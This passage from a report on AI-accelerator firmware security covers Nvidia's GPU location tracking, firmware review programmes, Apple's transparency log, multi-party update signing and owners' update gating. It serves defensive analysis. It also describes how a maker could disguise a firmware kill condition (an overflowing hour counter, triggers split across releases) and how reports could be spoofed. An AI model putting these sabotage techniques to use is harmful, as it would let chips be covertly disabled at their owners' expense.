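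The tracking requirements may differ from the committee's March version. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said negotiators softened the measure on chipmaking equipment. He also told Reuters that the legislation would impose an 18-month ban on exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H20.

### How Fleet Intelligence locates a chip

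Nvidia's location software is called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent regularly sends data about the server's GPUs to an Nvidia cloud service. The data include power use, temperatures, errors, and the health of the memory and the links between chips. Customers can use the data to find failing parts or servers with the wrong firmware. Nvidia built the agent partly from open-source tools.

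The service estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in the server's communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. For example, if a computer in Singapore messages a GPU that is meant to be there and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres in total, so the GPU is no more than 400 kilometres away. If the GPU had been moved to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would have taken at least 45 milliseconds.

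A busy network or an indirect cable route can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem nearer. The method therefore works well for confirming that a chip is close to an approved site but poorly for locating a missing chip. It also can't distinguish between two places that are close together, because each millisecond of uncertainty about how long the GPU takes to prepare its reply adds about 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

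Delay alone doesn't prove which chip answered. A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply for a GPU that had been moved to China. Attestation prevents this if the GPU signs each reply with its own secret key, because the computer in Singapore doesn't have the key, and forwarding the message to the real GPU would add to the delay.

That protection doesn't yet cover every chip in the service. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* lists Hopper among the supported generations, but lists attestation only for Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 and H20 can send reports, but the service can't confirm them cryptographically. The owner controls the server and can read the agent's source code, so a dishonest owner of Hopper chips might be able to send false reports.

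### What the agent can do

Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, so it can collect data but can't change a GPU's configuration or operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that if Nvidia discovered through the service that some of its GPUs were in China, it couldn't switch them off. Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how they got there.

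Customers can test the read-only claim more easily than most of Nvidia's security claims, because they can read the agent's code and watch the data it sends. But the claim covers only the agent. Nvidia's driver, which runs on the same server, and its firmware, which runs on the GPU, can both change how the chip operates.

Fleet Intelligence could also make a targeted update easier to plan. To disable one customer's chips, a maker would need to know their identities, and knowing their firmware versions would help. Fleet Intelligence collects both for legitimate reasons, and Nvidia presumably already has sales records that identify many of the same chips. There is no sign that Nvidia has used the data this way, but the possibility is a drawback of enrolling for customers worried about remote control.

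By late 2026, the CAC's claim about mature technology had proved half right. Nvidia could estimate a chip's location with software alone, but the owner had to install that software, and it couldn't shut the chip down.

### From optional to required

Nvidia called the service optional when announcing it in December 2025, in line with its August argument that customers should have useful software under their own control. Nvidia then introduced a requirement to take part in stages. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia first had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

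On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool would let them verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export rules. Nvidia said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of the millions it has sold.

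The announcement came in the same month as new US rules on remote access to chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, the sales chief of a server company with a regional base in Malaysia, complained to Martin that honest customers faced another layer of compliance. But he said his company would certainly use Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped get its orders approved.

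This consent is fairly limited. A neocloud in Malaysia knows about the agent and can inspect it, but a provider that refuses it may lose access to the chips its business depends on. Nvidia made an optional tool compulsory for these customers by changing its terms of business, without new hardware or firmware. A similar change could make a future driver compulsory, although Nvidia hasn't proposed that.

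The requirement will have little direct effect on a smuggler who buys through a fake company and never installs the agent. It may help indirectly, because a provider that buys 5,000 GPUs but enrols only 3,000 will have to explain the difference. Nvidia also still sends people to customers' sites to check that the chips are there. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

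## Independent firmware reviews and public logs of releases

Nvidia's customers can read the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent on their servers, but not the firmware of the GPUs it monitors. Some other makers give their source code to an independent reviewer, who publishes a summary. Apple publishes the software that runs its AI servers and records every release in a public log.

### The S.A.F.E. programme

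Large cloud companies often hire specialists to audit the firmware of devices they buy. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) explains that usually only the company that ordered the audit benefits, so a maker with five big customers might have to go through five audits. In 2023 the Open Compute Project, a nonprofit organisation for data-centre hardware, worked with Microsoft and Google to launch S.A.F.E., a shared programme intended to let one review serve every customer.

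The Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out the rules for reviewers. A committee approves them, mostly based on their sample reports, and puts new ones on probation for a year. It can withdraw approval at any time, for instance if a reviewer endorses firmware with login details written into the code. A maker chooses its reviewer from the approved list but can't use one it controls.

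The maker and the reviewer then agree on one of three scopes. Scope 1 covers the source code and the overall design, including the read-only start-up code. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of a device, such as a secure area and the main system. Scope 3 adds resistance to physical attacks. The reviewer does almost all of this by reading code. The maker fixes any faults found, and the reviewer checks the fixes.

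Most of the Scope 1 checklist is about ordinary security mistakes, but it also requires the reviewer to describe any function for updating, managing or commanding the device remotely, so that customers can decide how to isolate it. A shutdown command that the maker had written openly into the source code should appear in that description.

The full report normally stays confidential, but the public gets a short signed summary that lists each vulnerability with a severity score and gives the digest of the reviewed firmware version. An owner can compare that digest with the one in a chip's attestation report. A match shows that someone other than the maker has examined that version, which a match with Nvidia's own reference values can't show.

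*OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025), a guide from the approved reviewer NCC Group, says that S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result and that nothing becomes public unless the maker asks for it. A missing summary could therefore mean either that there was no review or that the review went badly. But a maker can't claim the programme's endorsement without publishing, and a reviewer can refuse to issue a summary if the maker has held back too much information.

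### Which devices have had a review

AMD's Instinct MI300X is the clearest case among AI accelerators. According to Bryankel, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype a public summary of a firmware review, which it did for this product line in 2023. That prototype is poor evidence about the firmware MI300X owners run today, because each new version needs its own review.

Other published reviews cover parts around the accelerator in a server. The memory maker SK hynix published a summary for one of its solid-state drives. AMI, which writes server firmware, had versions of its start-up firmware and management-controller firmware reviewed in 2024. The management controller is one route for commands to reach a GPU, so the review of its firmware is useful to an owner worried about remote shutdown.

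Reviewers have also examined Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chipmakers can build into their products. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in it, which the developers fixed before the report came out. Caliptra's code was already public, but that alone had not led people to find all of these vulnerabilities.

Buyers are starting to insist on reviews. According to the reviewer ivision, Microsoft now requires one every year for UEFI firmware (the modern replacement for the BIOS) that makers submit for its signature. In January 2026 the Open Compute Project added a list of security requirements called S.O.L.I.D., which applies to accelerators as well as servers (*How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, Semiconductor Engineering). The list requires a product to have a S.A.F.E. review and a published summary, but allows known vulnerabilities if the customer finds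 them acceptable (Hummel, 2026, *Requirements*).

The list also requires that owners be able to update firmware without physical access to the device, so they can fix faults in thousands of machines at once. Ruter's Chinese bus would probably meet this requirement, but its Dutch bus would not because it needs a cable for updates.

### What a reviewer could miss

Suppose an accelerator's firmware halves the clock speed on a certain date. If the source code does this by comparing the current date with a fixed one inside a power-management routine, a competent reviewer will ask why the comparison is there.

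A careful author would disguise the condition as a mistake. For example, the firmware could store the hours of use in a number that can't go above 32,767. In constant use, the count would overflow after about 3.7 years and turn negative. The firmware could treat a negative count as a sign of a failing sensor and slow the chip as a precaution. Each piece of that code looks reasonable on its own. A reviewer might overlook the overflow, or might report it as an ordinary bug, which the maker would fix without anyone learning whether it was deliberate.

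S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version because a clean version 7 is no evidence that version 8 is clean. Kondziela and colleagues describe follow-up reviews in which the maker supplies the changes since the last endorsed version and the reviewer concentrates on those. This makes frequent reviews affordable, and a newly added check of the date would stand out more in a small change than in the whole program. But a firmware developer could split a trigger condition between releases. For example, version 7 could add an hour counter for warranty claims, and version 8 could add one line that reads it.

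The maker could also show the reviewer clean source code and ship firmware built from different code. Preventing that requires a way to check that the shipped file was built from the reviewed code.

### Apple's log of releases

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers must decrypt a request to answer it, so users need some assurance about the software on them. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the service provides it:

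1. Apple adds the digests of all the code in a new release to a public log.
2. A server starts that release through secure boot and produces an attestation report.
3. The user's device checks that the server is genuine and that its report matches a release in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.

A server running unlogged software can't read the request. Apple also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update replaces it. The files include the program that starts the system and the firmware of the server's security processor, neither of which Apple had released unencrypted before.

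A transparency log must be append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't alter or remove one without detection. Most logs do this with a tree of digests. With four releases, the operator computes a digest of each, then a digest of the first two digests together and another of the last two. The operator then combines those two results into a final digest, called the root, and signs it.

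To prove that release 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the digest of release 4 and the combined digest of releases 1 and 2. A device can then compute the root and compare it with the signed one. For a log of a million releases, 20 digests are enough. Changing an old release would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could detect the change.

The operator could still show one log to a target and another to everybody else. People can detect this only by comparing the roots they were shown. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools Apple has released for checking the log's consistency and for downloading and running each release.

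### Secret releases and public ones

The log is most useful against a secret release aimed at one target. Suppose a government ordered Apple to copy one person's requests. If Apple put modified software on a few servers without logging it, the person's phone would refuse to use them. If Apple logged it, researchers would see an unexplained entry and could later examine the software. Apple also routes requests through an outside company that hides the user's internet address, so the modified servers would have trouble identifying the target.

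The phone's check is Apple software too, and a phone update could remove it. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues therefore reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). They found that the devices use the published protocol, with some deviations in how they handle access tokens.

A harmful release that goes to everyone gets a log entry like any other, so someone still has to read the code and notice the harm. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small model of Apple's system, which they built because outsiders can't run their own programs on Apple's live servers. They wrote two programs that process photographs and put both in a simulated log. Both programs returned the same processed photograph, but one kept nothing while the other kept about 48 kilobytes of data calculated from it.

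Both programs passed the attestation and log checks with all 27 test photographs, and their output files were byte-for-byte identical. Husain and Nguyen could use the data the second program had kept to reconstruct, almost perfectly, the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph it had used. They don't suggest that Apple keeps such data. The two programs had different digests, but nobody can tell from a digest which program is harmful.

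A dormant planted condition would be even harder to notice than this hidden copying. A log has another weakness on AI chips, because a condition can use the identity key in the fuses to single out one customer's chips without a separate release. The log would still help because the other customers would have the same file, and any of them who could read it could find the condition.

Outsiders do find faults in published systems. In August 2026, Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, the founder of Sentry, $150,000 for finding a flaw that could redirect data from Private Cloud Compute (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*).

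The owner's installation software would have to refuse firmware that isn't in the public log, because there is no phone between an AI chip and its maker to do this. S.O.L.I.D. says only that a log of signed firmware would be "preferable".

### Matching source code to the shipped file

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often aren't, because the compiler may record the time, the name of a folder or the order in which it happened to read the files. Once the developers remove these differences, an outsider can compile the reviewed source code and compare the digest with that of the shipped file. (The outsider can't reproduce the maker's signature, so the comparison has to leave it out.)

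This check would catch a condition that someone, such as an insider with access to the build system, added after the review. If the reviewer missed a condition in the source code, the check would miss it too, because the compiler would reproduce it.

Apple's builds are not reproducible, according to Dittmar and colleagues, and Apple has published only part of the source code. Researchers can read the shipped files as machine code but can't confirm that the published source code produced them. For example, the source code includes a check on the signature of a token that shows a device may use the service, but the live servers accepted tokens with invalid signatures. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the check doesn't seem to be active. An attacker would still have needed another valid token. If a setting had turned the check off, even a reproducible build might not have revealed this.

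Encrypting the shipped file prevents the comparison. An outsider's build produces unencrypted code, and without the key nobody can encrypt that code to match the shipped file or decrypt the shipped file to match the code. The owner of an encrypted driver file could know its digest, have the complete source code, and still be unable to check whether the file was built from that code.

To let outsiders check encrypted firmware, the maker could give a reviewer the decryption key or publish the readable file some months later. The chip could also decrypt its firmware, compute a digest of the readable code and put that digest in its attestation report. An outsider could then compare it with the digest of their own build without needing the key. They would have to trust the part of the chip that computes the digest, which is a good reason to make that part small and open, as Caliptra is.

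Apple may soon have to apply its approach to Nvidia's closed firmware. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where the servers use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple says that its transparency guarantees cover every component "from firmware through the host" and promises to publish all binaries. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the host software is open source. Neither announcement specifies whether outsiders will be able to read the GPU firmware. If Apple published it only in encrypted form, the log would still reveal a secret release, but nobody outside Nvidia could look for a planted condition.

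### Open chip guarantees

The most ambitious plan of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and Aarne describe. It is mainly meant to let AI developers prove that they are following rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without revealing their models. Countries that distrust each other would have to accept the same hardware, so it would need to be free of backdoors and open to examination by all of them.

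The design combines a Guarantee Processor, which monitors the accelerator's work and can restrict it, with a Secure Enclosure that protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The processor's design and code would be open source, and outsiders could verify that a finished system worked as intended. The processor would accept an update only if enough members of a fixed group had approved it. Different kinds of update could need approval from different parties.

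This would make a planted condition much harder to introduce than under S.A.F.E. or Apple's log. An insider at the maker, or a thief with the maker's key, couldn't install one alone. Every party could have its own experts read the new code before approving it, and reproducible builds would let them confirm that the file matched that code. They could all still miss a well-hidden condition, but whoever planted it would have to fool several hostile reviewers. The parties would also have to protect the approval rules, because an update could change who must approve later updates.

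FlexHEG would keep remote control, but it would openly restrict the owner and divide the power to change those restrictions. In the strictest version, the enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator if it detected tampering, so a false alarm could destroy a working chip.

### Trade secrets and security

Makers' most obvious objection is that their source code contains trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that building their design into an accelerator would need a lot of help from its maker, and that proprietary technology could get in the way. The Open Compute Project faces similar competitive objections to sharing code, and its S.A.F.E. program answers them with confidentiality. IOActive, a reviewer, promises in its brochure *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) to keep source code secret while publishing the signed summary. This seems to be a good answer for a cloud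 company that trusts the reviewer, but the Chinese government would hardly rely on an American reviewer's word about an American chip.

*πCreds* (2026) proposes replacing the human reviewer with an AI model. The model would run in a sealed part of a computer, read the secret code and issue a signed finding tied to the code's digest. Outsiders could verify which model had done the audit without seeing the code. But a dishonest maker with access to the same model could privately test different ways of hiding malicious code until the model failed to detect it.

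Petrie and Aarne address the concern about trade secrets by proposing to open only a small part of the design. The Guarantee Processor could be a separate block on the chip, or a third party could build it into the network card. Either way, the accelerator's design would stay private. Caliptra is some evidence that chip makers can accept this, since IOActive lists Nvidia and AMD among its founders.

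Makers can also object that publishing code helps attackers. As with microcode patches, delaying publication solves most of this problem. S.A.F.E. already lets a maker withhold a finding for up to about 90 days while it prepares a fix, and Apple already has up to 90 days to publish a release.

Opening only a small part of the system to review leaves a risk for an owner who fears the chip's maker. If the Guarantee Processor were in the network card, outsiders could examine all of its code, but the GPU next to it would still run closed firmware that only Nvidia could sign. An update to that firmware could stop the GPU without changing the open part.

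## Deciding which updates a chip will accept

Reviews and logs can help an owner judge a release, but the chip's own check depends on the signing key staying secret. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole about a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including keys for signing software.

### The keys stolen from Nvidia

According to Threatpost (2022), the thieves took source code, hardware schematics, drivers, firmware and the scrambled passwords of more than 71,000 employee accounts. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia confirmed losing employee credentials and proprietary information.

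The signing keys belonged to two expired certificates for Windows software. A certificate is public, but signing software with it requires the matching private key. The thieves had the private keys too, according to Roche (2022) in *Protecting the Software Supply Chain*. Within days of the leak, criminals were using the keys to make password-stealing tools and remote-control programs look like Nvidia software. Windows usually rejects software signed with an expired certificate, but it applies a looser rule to certificates issued before July 29, 2015, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

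Neither certificate could be used to approve GPU firmware. Windows checks them on the host computer, while the H100's Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks Nvidia's firmware signatures inside the GPU, as Gu and colleagues describe. A stolen firmware key would be far more serious, but Nvidia didn't mention one in its statement, and no forged GPU firmware seems to have come to light since. A commenter on AleksandarK's article who looked through the leaked files found Nvidia's signing program but doubted that the firmware keys were there. This is weak evidence, since the commenter admitted not having looked closely.

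The Windows keys were dangerous because a driver has extensive privileges on the host. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, found that attackers had used drivers signed with certificates stolen from one unnamed victim to switch off security tools elsewhere. The attackers, some of them teenagers, mostly used simple methods. They found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet and offered up to $20,000 a week for inside access to telephone companies. A government that wanted a chipmaker's signing key could offer much more.

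Windows administrators did have a good defence. David Weston, a Microsoft security executive, pointed out that they could set Windows to load only specific versions of Nvidia's drivers. This blocks malware even if it has a valid Nvidia signature, because the administrator must also have approved it. A chip could enforce a similar rule itself.

### A signature from the owner

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that NCC Group reviewed, provides for a signature from the chip's owner as well as its maker. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that hosts the project, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded it and settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre, or 0.03% of the area of an H100.

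Suppose a maker signs a new release and sends it to an owner, who tests it and adds a second signature. According to the specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the chip's read-only code then does the following at start-up:

1. It compares the maker's list of public keys with a digest in the fuses, and checks that nobody has revoked the key in use.
2. It compares the owner's public key with a stored digest, if the chip has one.
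3. It verifies both signatures.
4. It checks each piece of firmware against the digests that the maker and owner signed.
5. It compares the release's security version number with a counter in the fuses, and rejects the release if its number is lower.

The owner can veto firmware only if the chip stores a digest of the owner's key, which is optional. Without the digest, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware. Someone who stole the maker's key could then create their own owner key, sign the firmware with both keys and get it accepted. The chip's attestation report would include the unfamiliar owner key, so a careful owner could notice, but only after the firmware had started.

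The owner also needs to know which firmware the second signature covers. In Caliptra's passive mode, it covers only Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra records digests of the chip's other firmware but lets the maker's start-up code decide whether to run it. If a future GPU worked this way, Nvidia could still replace the main control firmware without the owner's signature. In Caliptra's newer subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware, which could make the owner's veto much more useful.

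Caliptra also lets the maker revoke a stolen key and sign with another. According to CHIPS Alliance's description of the start-up code, the maker can have up to four keys of the conventional type, each with a fuse bit that revokes it. But a chip that has been in storage since the theft will accept updates signed with the stolen key until someone sets that key's fuse bit.

The buyer of a used chip needs to replace the seller's key. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes another open-source root of trust, in which either the chip's creator or its current owner endorses the new owner's keys. If a maker could endorse new keys without the current owner's consent, it could get around the veto by appointing a new "owner".

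The CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1 of Caliptra's hardware design in October 2025. It has said that AMD is committed to using Caliptra in its server chips, and the project's targets include GPUs. But ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*, from late 2025, says that no vendor had yet announced a specific product line with Caliptra. The CHIPS Alliance listed sessions with Nvidia speakers for an October 2026 conference, but that doesn't show that any Nvidia GPU contains Caliptra. A buyer who wants an accelerator with Caliptra should ask the maker to confirm in writing that the chip has it, whether the owner's key is stored on the chip, and what firmware it covers.

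### Two signatures out of three

Requiring both the maker and the owner to sign each update protects against a single stolen key, but losing either key would block all further updates. A chip could instead store three public keys and accept an update signed with any two of the matching private keys. The maker might hold one private key, the owner another, and an independent reviewer the third.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of being stolen over five years, and also a 5% chance of being lost, with all these events independent. The chance that a thief gets enough keys to sign a release, or that the holders lose too many to sign one, depends on the rule:

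| Signatures required | Thief can sign a release | Holders can no longer sign one |
|---|---|---|
| One key, with no spare | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three keys | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The real advantage would probably be smaller, because the risks aren't independent. Two holders might use the same signing equipment, or one government might be able to give orders to both. An American chipmaker and an American reviewer would be poor protection for a Chinese owner, however well they guarded their keys.

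A two-of-three rule also lets the maker and the reviewer approve an update that the owner opposes. An owner who wants a veto needs a stricter rule, such as one requiring the owner's signature plus one from either the maker or the reviewer. But that rule would let the owner and reviewer install firmware without the maker's approval, which few makers would accept. It would also defeat a licensing scheme like Petrie's, since the owner would need only one other signature to remove the licence check.

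Whichever rule the parties choose, changing it should need at least as many signatures as an ordinary update.

### A state that distrusts the designer

Shared approval is harder when one party distrusts the company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues consider this case in their plan for verifying international agreements on AI. The plan has six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Firmware matters most for the checks that run on the chips.

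Suppose the United States and China agree on limits for AI training, and American inspectors want to rely on the firmware of Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. The chips' designer could sign an update that hides a forbidden training run. If the data centre used Nvidia chips instead, China would worry that Nvidia could sign an update that stopped the chips from working.

Baker and colleagues say the parties would need a secure way to revoke the designer's keys, so that the designer couldn't abuse its usual power to sign updates. A natural replacement would be to require both states to sign every update. Either state could then block a harmful update, but also an urgent repair.

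A chip with Caliptra checks its firmware's signatures at every start. If the states revoked all the designer's keys, the chip would reject its existing firmware and fail to start. To avoid this, they would have to arrange for jointly held keys when the chip was made, or use a design that could securely replace the designer's keys later.

The states also couldn't rely on the designer's reference values for attestation. Baker and colleagues suggest that the states create their own by jointly simulating a correct start-up in a protected computing environment, where both could record the expected digests without revealing private code.

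The designer might also have kept a copy of the factory secret from which the chip's identity key is derived. Caliptra lets an owner add new random values to the chip after delivery, producing a new identity key that someone with only the factory secret couldn't work out. But the owner has to register the new key securely, because anyone with the factory secret could impersonate the chip during registration.

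Even with trustworthy reports, the agreed firmware might be present only during inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that it stays in place:

- An update could remove the option to turn off secure boot.
- A permanent counter could advance on every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
- Inspectors could request attestation at random times and require an answer too quickly for the owner to swap the firmware.
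- Outside sensors, such as electricity meters, could help show that the chip had been running continuously.

The counter would have to be large. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 2.5 seconds, so a cheat could run forbidden firmware for just long enough to restore the old reading. A 64-bit counter would take about 344 years to return to zero. The random requests, however, need a connection that an isolated data centre may not allow.

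Most of this would be difficult on today's chips. Baker and colleagues think the chips' security features are unlikely to withstand a determined state, and estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors visiting a data centre could count the chips and install cameras, but neither would show what a new firmware release does.

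### An owner's procedure

An owner of H100s can't add a signature requirement to the chips, but can control which updates reach them. This practice, called update gating, doesn't require the maker's help. For example, an owner with 10,000 chips who receives a new driver containing new firmware can decide whether to install it on them.

The owner first has to prevent accidental updates. Servers often update their software automatically, so administrators should lock the driver version on every machine and limit who can send firmware through the management controllers. They should save each new update file, record its digest and compare it with the digests other customers recorded. If the digests match, the owner did not receive a special file, but the shared file could still contain code that activates only on this owner's chips.

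The owner then installs the update on 1% of the chips, chosen at random, and runs ordinary work on them for 14 days. If a fault appears immediately in 3% of chips, a trial on 100 chips has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected chip. But 14 days is only 336 hours, so the trial will miss a condition that slows each chip after 500 hours.

Installing the update in stages helps because the trial chips will always have run it longer than the others, so a problem can still appear on them first after the trial ends. The following schedule assumes that the chips run continuously and that the firmware starts counting when the owner installs it.

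| Day of installation | Chips updated that day | Total updated | Day these chips reach 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 20.8 |
| 14 | 900 | 1,000 | 34.8 |
| 28 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 48.8 |
| 42 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 62.8 |

On day 21, the owner would see 100 chips slow down while 9,000 were still running the old firmware. The 900 chips updated on day 14 would have almost two weeks before they slowed down too, enough time to restore their old firmware if the chips still accepted it. If the condition were set at 5,000 hours, all 10,000 chips would have the update before the trial group slowed down, but the owner would still have two weeks to act before the next group did.

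Installing an update in stages doesn't help much against a condition based on a date. If the date is six months away, every chip in the schedule will have the update by then. The owner could keep 1,000 chips one release behind the rest, which would preserve some working capacity and give engineers an older version to compare with the new one.

After each stage, the owner should use attestation to check that every updated chip has the approved firmware. A report that covers only the current firmware could miss an intruder who installed a different version for an hour and then restored the approved one. To catch this, Caliptra keeps a cumulative record of updates to its own firmware. Each update combines the record's old value with the new firmware's digest, so a chip that went from version A to B to C has a different value from one that went directly from A to C. A full power-off resets the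 record, so the owner needs to check it before then.

The owner also needs to be able to restore the old firmware. That means saving the old driver and board firmware, and testing the rollback on a few machines before updating the rest. If the chips reject their old firmware, it is much better to find out when only 100 of them have the new version.

### The costs of holding back

Delaying updates leaves known flaws unpatched. In the schedule above, 6,000 chips wait six weeks for every security fix. That would have been barely fast enough for AMD's EntrySign fix, which computer makers received almost seven weeks before Google's announcement. An owner whose computer maker took two weeks to release the fix would have finished installing it after the announcement.

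Such flaws are common. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. But nobody has publicly identified a planted shutdown condition in an AI chip's firmware. For most companies, delaying an update by six weeks is therefore probably riskier than installing it promptly. This may not be true for a government that expects a conflict with the chipmaker's home country.

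An owner can shorten the schedule for urgent fixes, perhaps to two days of testing before installing them everywhere. But someone could then label a harmful update urgent to get it past the trial. The owner could reduce this risk by first using other protections, such as blocking the network route that attackers need, and by still updating some chips last.

Rollback protection makes the decision harder because the owner may be unable to undo an update. Suppose releases 7 and 8 both have security version 5, and release 9 has security version 6. The owner can switch between 7 and 8, but once the chip's counter reaches 6, the chip will reject both. If release 9 then turns out to slow the chip after 500 hours, the owner will have to wait for the maker to issue a repair.

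Leaving the counter at 5 until the last stage is complete would keep that option open, but it would also let an intruder reinstall release 7 and use the flaw that release 9 fixed. That risk may be acceptable for six weeks in a well-guarded data centre, but the maker might not offer the choice. If release 9 raises the counter when it first starts, even the 100 trial chips can't return to release 7.

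The counter can run out, so makers have a reason not to raise it too often. Caliptra's specification requires its counters to support a value of at least 64 and states that sparing use is expected. A counter with that minimum would run out in just over five years if the maker raised it every month. Caliptra also has a fuse that turns off its rollback protection, for companies that prefer to manage old versions in another part of the server.

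Refusing updates also becomes harder over time. New software may need a recent driver, the maker may stop supporting old versions, and later fixes may depend on earlier ones, as they did after EntrySign.

Gating updates also does not protect against a condition already in the firmware at purchase, and refusing every update could preserve one that a later release would have removed. Buying chips from more than one maker would limit the damage.

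### NIST and EU rules

Official rules on updates mostly address outside attackers and careless makers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, in 2018. They cover protecting firmware from unauthorised changes, detecting corruption and recovering a working version. CHIPS Alliance says Caliptra helps to meet requirements that include checking signatures before firmware runs and blocking unauthorised returns to older versions with known weaknesses.

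A harmful release signed by the maker could satisfy all of these requirements. Caliptra's owner signature goes further by letting someone other than the maker help decide which authentic firmware may run. SP 800-193 is also guidance, so a chipmaker has to follow it only if a contract or another rule requires it.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell products with digital components in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on September 11, 2026, and to meet its main security requirements starting December 11, 2027. Makers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless they expect customers to use the product for less time.

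Gating can be compatible with the act's preference for automatic security updates where they are appropriate, because users must be able to opt out and to postpone updates. The act's preamble also says that the automatic-update requirement doesn't apply to products for professional networks whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates. An owner of 10,000 AI chips could therefore still install updates in stages.

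The act's most useful rule for such an owner requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates that add or change functions, where technically feasible. The owner could then install a small security fix within days and test new functions for months. A smaller update would also give a reviewer less code to read, although the maker would still decide what each update contained.
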